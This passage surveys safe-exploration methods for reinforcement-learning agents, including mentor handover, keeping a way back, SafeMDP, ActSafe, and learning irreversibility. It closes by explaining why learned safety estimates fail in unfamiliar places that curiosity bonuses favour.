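The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but Mentee's designer has to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster in question. The mentor also has to be available whenever Mentee hands over, whatever the situation. Cohen and colleagues think it is better to have the mentor watch and veto dangerous actions if the mentor can recognise them. Mentee relies instead on a mentor who in practice never takes those actions. A pilot, for example, might never fly a certain fatal sequence of manoeuvres, yet fail to recognise it when an agent begins it. The drawback is that Mentee explores only what the mentor does, so it may never find out what is in a corridor the mentor never enters.

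Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger kind of result. They compare the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state but acts independently, so an agent that falls into a pit early gets no credit for behaving sensibly there. Their agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations. It asks the mentor what to do when its current state is too far from every state in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. Over T steps, both the agent's shortfall in reward and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than T.

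However, both bounds grow only slightly more slowly than T, the number of steps. If n numbers describe the state, the bounds grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. The agent also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a state is, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

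### Keep a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore by itself, provided that it can probably get home. They imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random moment. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if a return policy exists that would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Update the beliefs about the environment and calculate any exploration bonus.
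2. Find the best policy for returning.
3. Find the policy that earns the most reward and bonus while keeping the estimated chance of return above δ.
4. Take one action and start again.

The return policy has to be the same for every world the agent thinks possible. Suppose a ledge has two ways off, one of which is fatal, and the agent can't tell which. A way back exists in either case, but stepping onto the ledge is unsafe because the agent wouldn't know which way to take. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm uses a lower bound on the chance of return. This keeps the guarantee but rules out some safe policies.

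A simulated rover ran for 15,000 steps on a map of two square kilometres of Mars, with a belief about how the height of the ground varied. The table shows how much the entropy of the height map fell, which measures how much the rover learned.

| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Among the safe explorers, more caution meant less learning. But the rover with no safety requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. The safety percentages apply to each new plan, not to the whole mission, so an agent that took a fresh 2% risk with each of 100 plans would have only a 13% chance of getting through them all.

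In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) present SafeMDP, an algorithm that starts from a few states the designer knows to be safe and enlarges this set. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats nearby states as similar, to estimate each state's safety with a margin of error. It adds a state only if the state is safe even on a pessimistic estimate and the agent can both reach it from the set and return through safe states. The agent then travels to the state with the most uncertain estimate among those that could enlarge the set, takes a measurement and repeats the process.

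Suppose a place needs a safety score of at least 3, and the score can't change by more than 1 per metre. If the agent knows that its current position scores 5, it can certify everything within two metres as safe. If that score has a margin of error of 1.5, it can certify only what is within half a metre. The method relies on a known limit to how abruptly safety can change, which a sheer drop exceeds. It also requires the agent to know where each move leads.

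On a smaller map of Mars, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that was safely reachable. A version that checked the slope but not whether it could get back soon got stuck. Another version went to the safe place it was most uncertain about, whether or not the visit could enlarge the safe set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the map in the same number of steps. The agent therefore has to be curious about where the boundary of the safe set lies, not only about what is inside it. Even SafeMDP can't cross a dangerous strip to reach safe ground beyond it, so that ground remains unexplored.

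### Look for information about safety

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, turn that kind of curiosity into an information-gain reward. Their problem is simpler, because the agent chooses settings to try, such as those of a machine, and doesn't have to travel between them. It picks the most informative setting among those that are safe with high probability. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that this method maximises information about which settings are safe, while other methods follow uncertainty about the function as a whole. Bottero and colleagues prove that the agent respects the safety limit with high probability and can learn where the limit lies to any precision. The proof assumes that the Gaussian process describes the real limit well.

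*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to agents that learn a dynamics model. It treats uncertainty optimistically for curiosity and pessimistically for safety. It looks for the policy that leads to the most uncertain transitions while keeping expected harm below a limit under every model it considers plausible. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the task reward and keeps the same safety limit.

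Suppose the cost limit is 5, and five models predict costs of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 for a plan. An agent that used the average, 3, would go ahead, but ActSafe rejects the plan because one model predicts a cost above the limit.

In two small control tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe caused no harm during ten episodes of exploration. A version without the pessimism and an ordinary curious agent both caused harm. The tradeoff was that ActSafe earned a lower task reward afterwards.

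ActSafe's guarantee requires at least one policy the designer already knows is safe, and a model whose margins of error are right. A neural network with random starting weights provides neither. In the tests with camera images, the agents therefore began with 200,000 steps without penalties for harm. After that, ActSafe broke the limit much less than the methods it was compared with. This warm-up was under 5% of all the data, but it might be the most dangerous part for a robot without a simulator. The tests also ran in episodes, so the agents could keep learning after a mistake.

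### Learn which steps cannot be reversed

An agent could instead learn from its own experience which steps it can't undo. Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed Reversibility-Aware Exploration, which, according to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), trains a classifier to predict whether a move from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. Glasses often fall off tables and shatter, but shattered glasses never return to the table whole, so a well-trained classifier should mark the fall as irreversible, and the agent can avoid it.

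*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for using the same threshold everywhere and for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead, which means it can miss a long route back. The paper proposes instead to estimate directly how often the agent manages to return, and to roll back bad steps. Shaik and Venkataraman included this approach in a test where a moving point could fall into a force field too strong to escape. As the field grew, it trapped every agent that had to manage without resets, including the rollback agent and several designed for safety.

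They also identify a limitation of classifiers based on the order of events. A motionless object looks the same forwards or backwards, whether it lies out of reach or rests harmlessly on the table. The classifier may still classify a fall as irreversible if it has been trained on falls, but it can't detect from a motionless scene whether the agent is already trapped.

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a network to give each state a number, h, that tends to rise as time passes. The agent then loses reward for any step that raises it:

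new reward = old reward − β × max(h after the step − h before it, 0)

The old reward may already include a curiosity bonus, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the vase example, breaking a hundred vases raises h about a hundred times as much as breaking one.

The network learns from an agent that acts at random, because data from someone who repairs pottery, for example, could teach it that vases tend to go from broken to whole. But a random agent sees little of a complicated environment, and it has to break some vases to provide the data. Two states can also have the same h even when no path connects them, so a step without a penalty isn't necessarily reversible. The penalty also applies to useful steps, so an agent that has to cut wood or seal a box would lose reward for doing its job.

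### Make the mistakes in a simulator

If a simulator exists, the agent can explore freely in it and use only the finished policy on the real machine. Shaik and Venkataraman report that MoReFree, an agent that plans with a world model, got trapped in the force field while exploring, but its final policy crossed the field fast enough not to be caught. In a simulator, the early failures would have done no damage.

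A designer can also use a simulator to identify irreversible states. Shaik and Venkataraman save the state, try recovery methods suited to the task, record whether any succeeds, and then restore the saved state. Some of the states they label irreversible may be reversible, because failing to find a way back doesn't prove that none exists.

All of this assumes the simulator contains the hazards of the real world. If it has no staircase, the agent can't learn to avoid one, and if its floor is less slippery than the real one, the agent may learn to cross too fast. As and colleagues note that real environments rarely match a simulator's assumptions exactly. Switching off the curiosity bonus before deployment removes the agent's incentive to look for the differences, but it also stops the agent from deliberately learning about them.

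### Safety estimates fail where curiosity leads

A learned safety estimate is least reliable where the agent has little data, which is also where a curiosity bonus sends it. Testing the estimate on ordinary data can hide this problem. Suppose 0.1% of the actions it classifies as safe are fatal in familiar places and 5% are fatal in unfamiliar ones. If 98% of the test data come from familiar places, the measured fatality rate is about 0.2%. At that rate, an agent would have an 82% chance of surviving 100 such actions, but a curious agent that takes all 100 in unfamiliar places has a 0.6% chance.

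Being pessimistic about unfamiliar places helps only if the agent recognises them as unfamiliar. ActSafe's version for camera images measures unfamiliarity by how much several networks disagree, but the networks can agree on a wrong prediction about places they have never seen. In ActSafe, this mistake also removes the exploration bonus, so the bonus doesn't draw the agent there. A bonus computed separately, for example by random network distillation, can still attract the agent to a dangerous place that the safety check fails to flag.

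In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) argues that optimism about the unknown makes sense only if later gains can make up for early mistakes. The paper's algorithm has no mentor and learns from an action only when it can guarantee that an error wouldn't be catastrophic, which in effect restricts it to fairly familiar inputs. Otherwise it abstains, which the theory assumes is always safe. Stopping is usually safe for a robot on level ground, but not for a drone in flight or a car on a motorway.

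Before relying on any of these methods, a designer should hold back entire rooms or types of hazard from training and measure how often the safety estimate rates a fatal action there as safe. A random sample of logged transitions is not an adequate test, because nearly all of them will resemble the training data. If the error rate is high in the held-back rooms, the agent should get no bonus for entering a new room until a person has checked it or a simulator has covered it.
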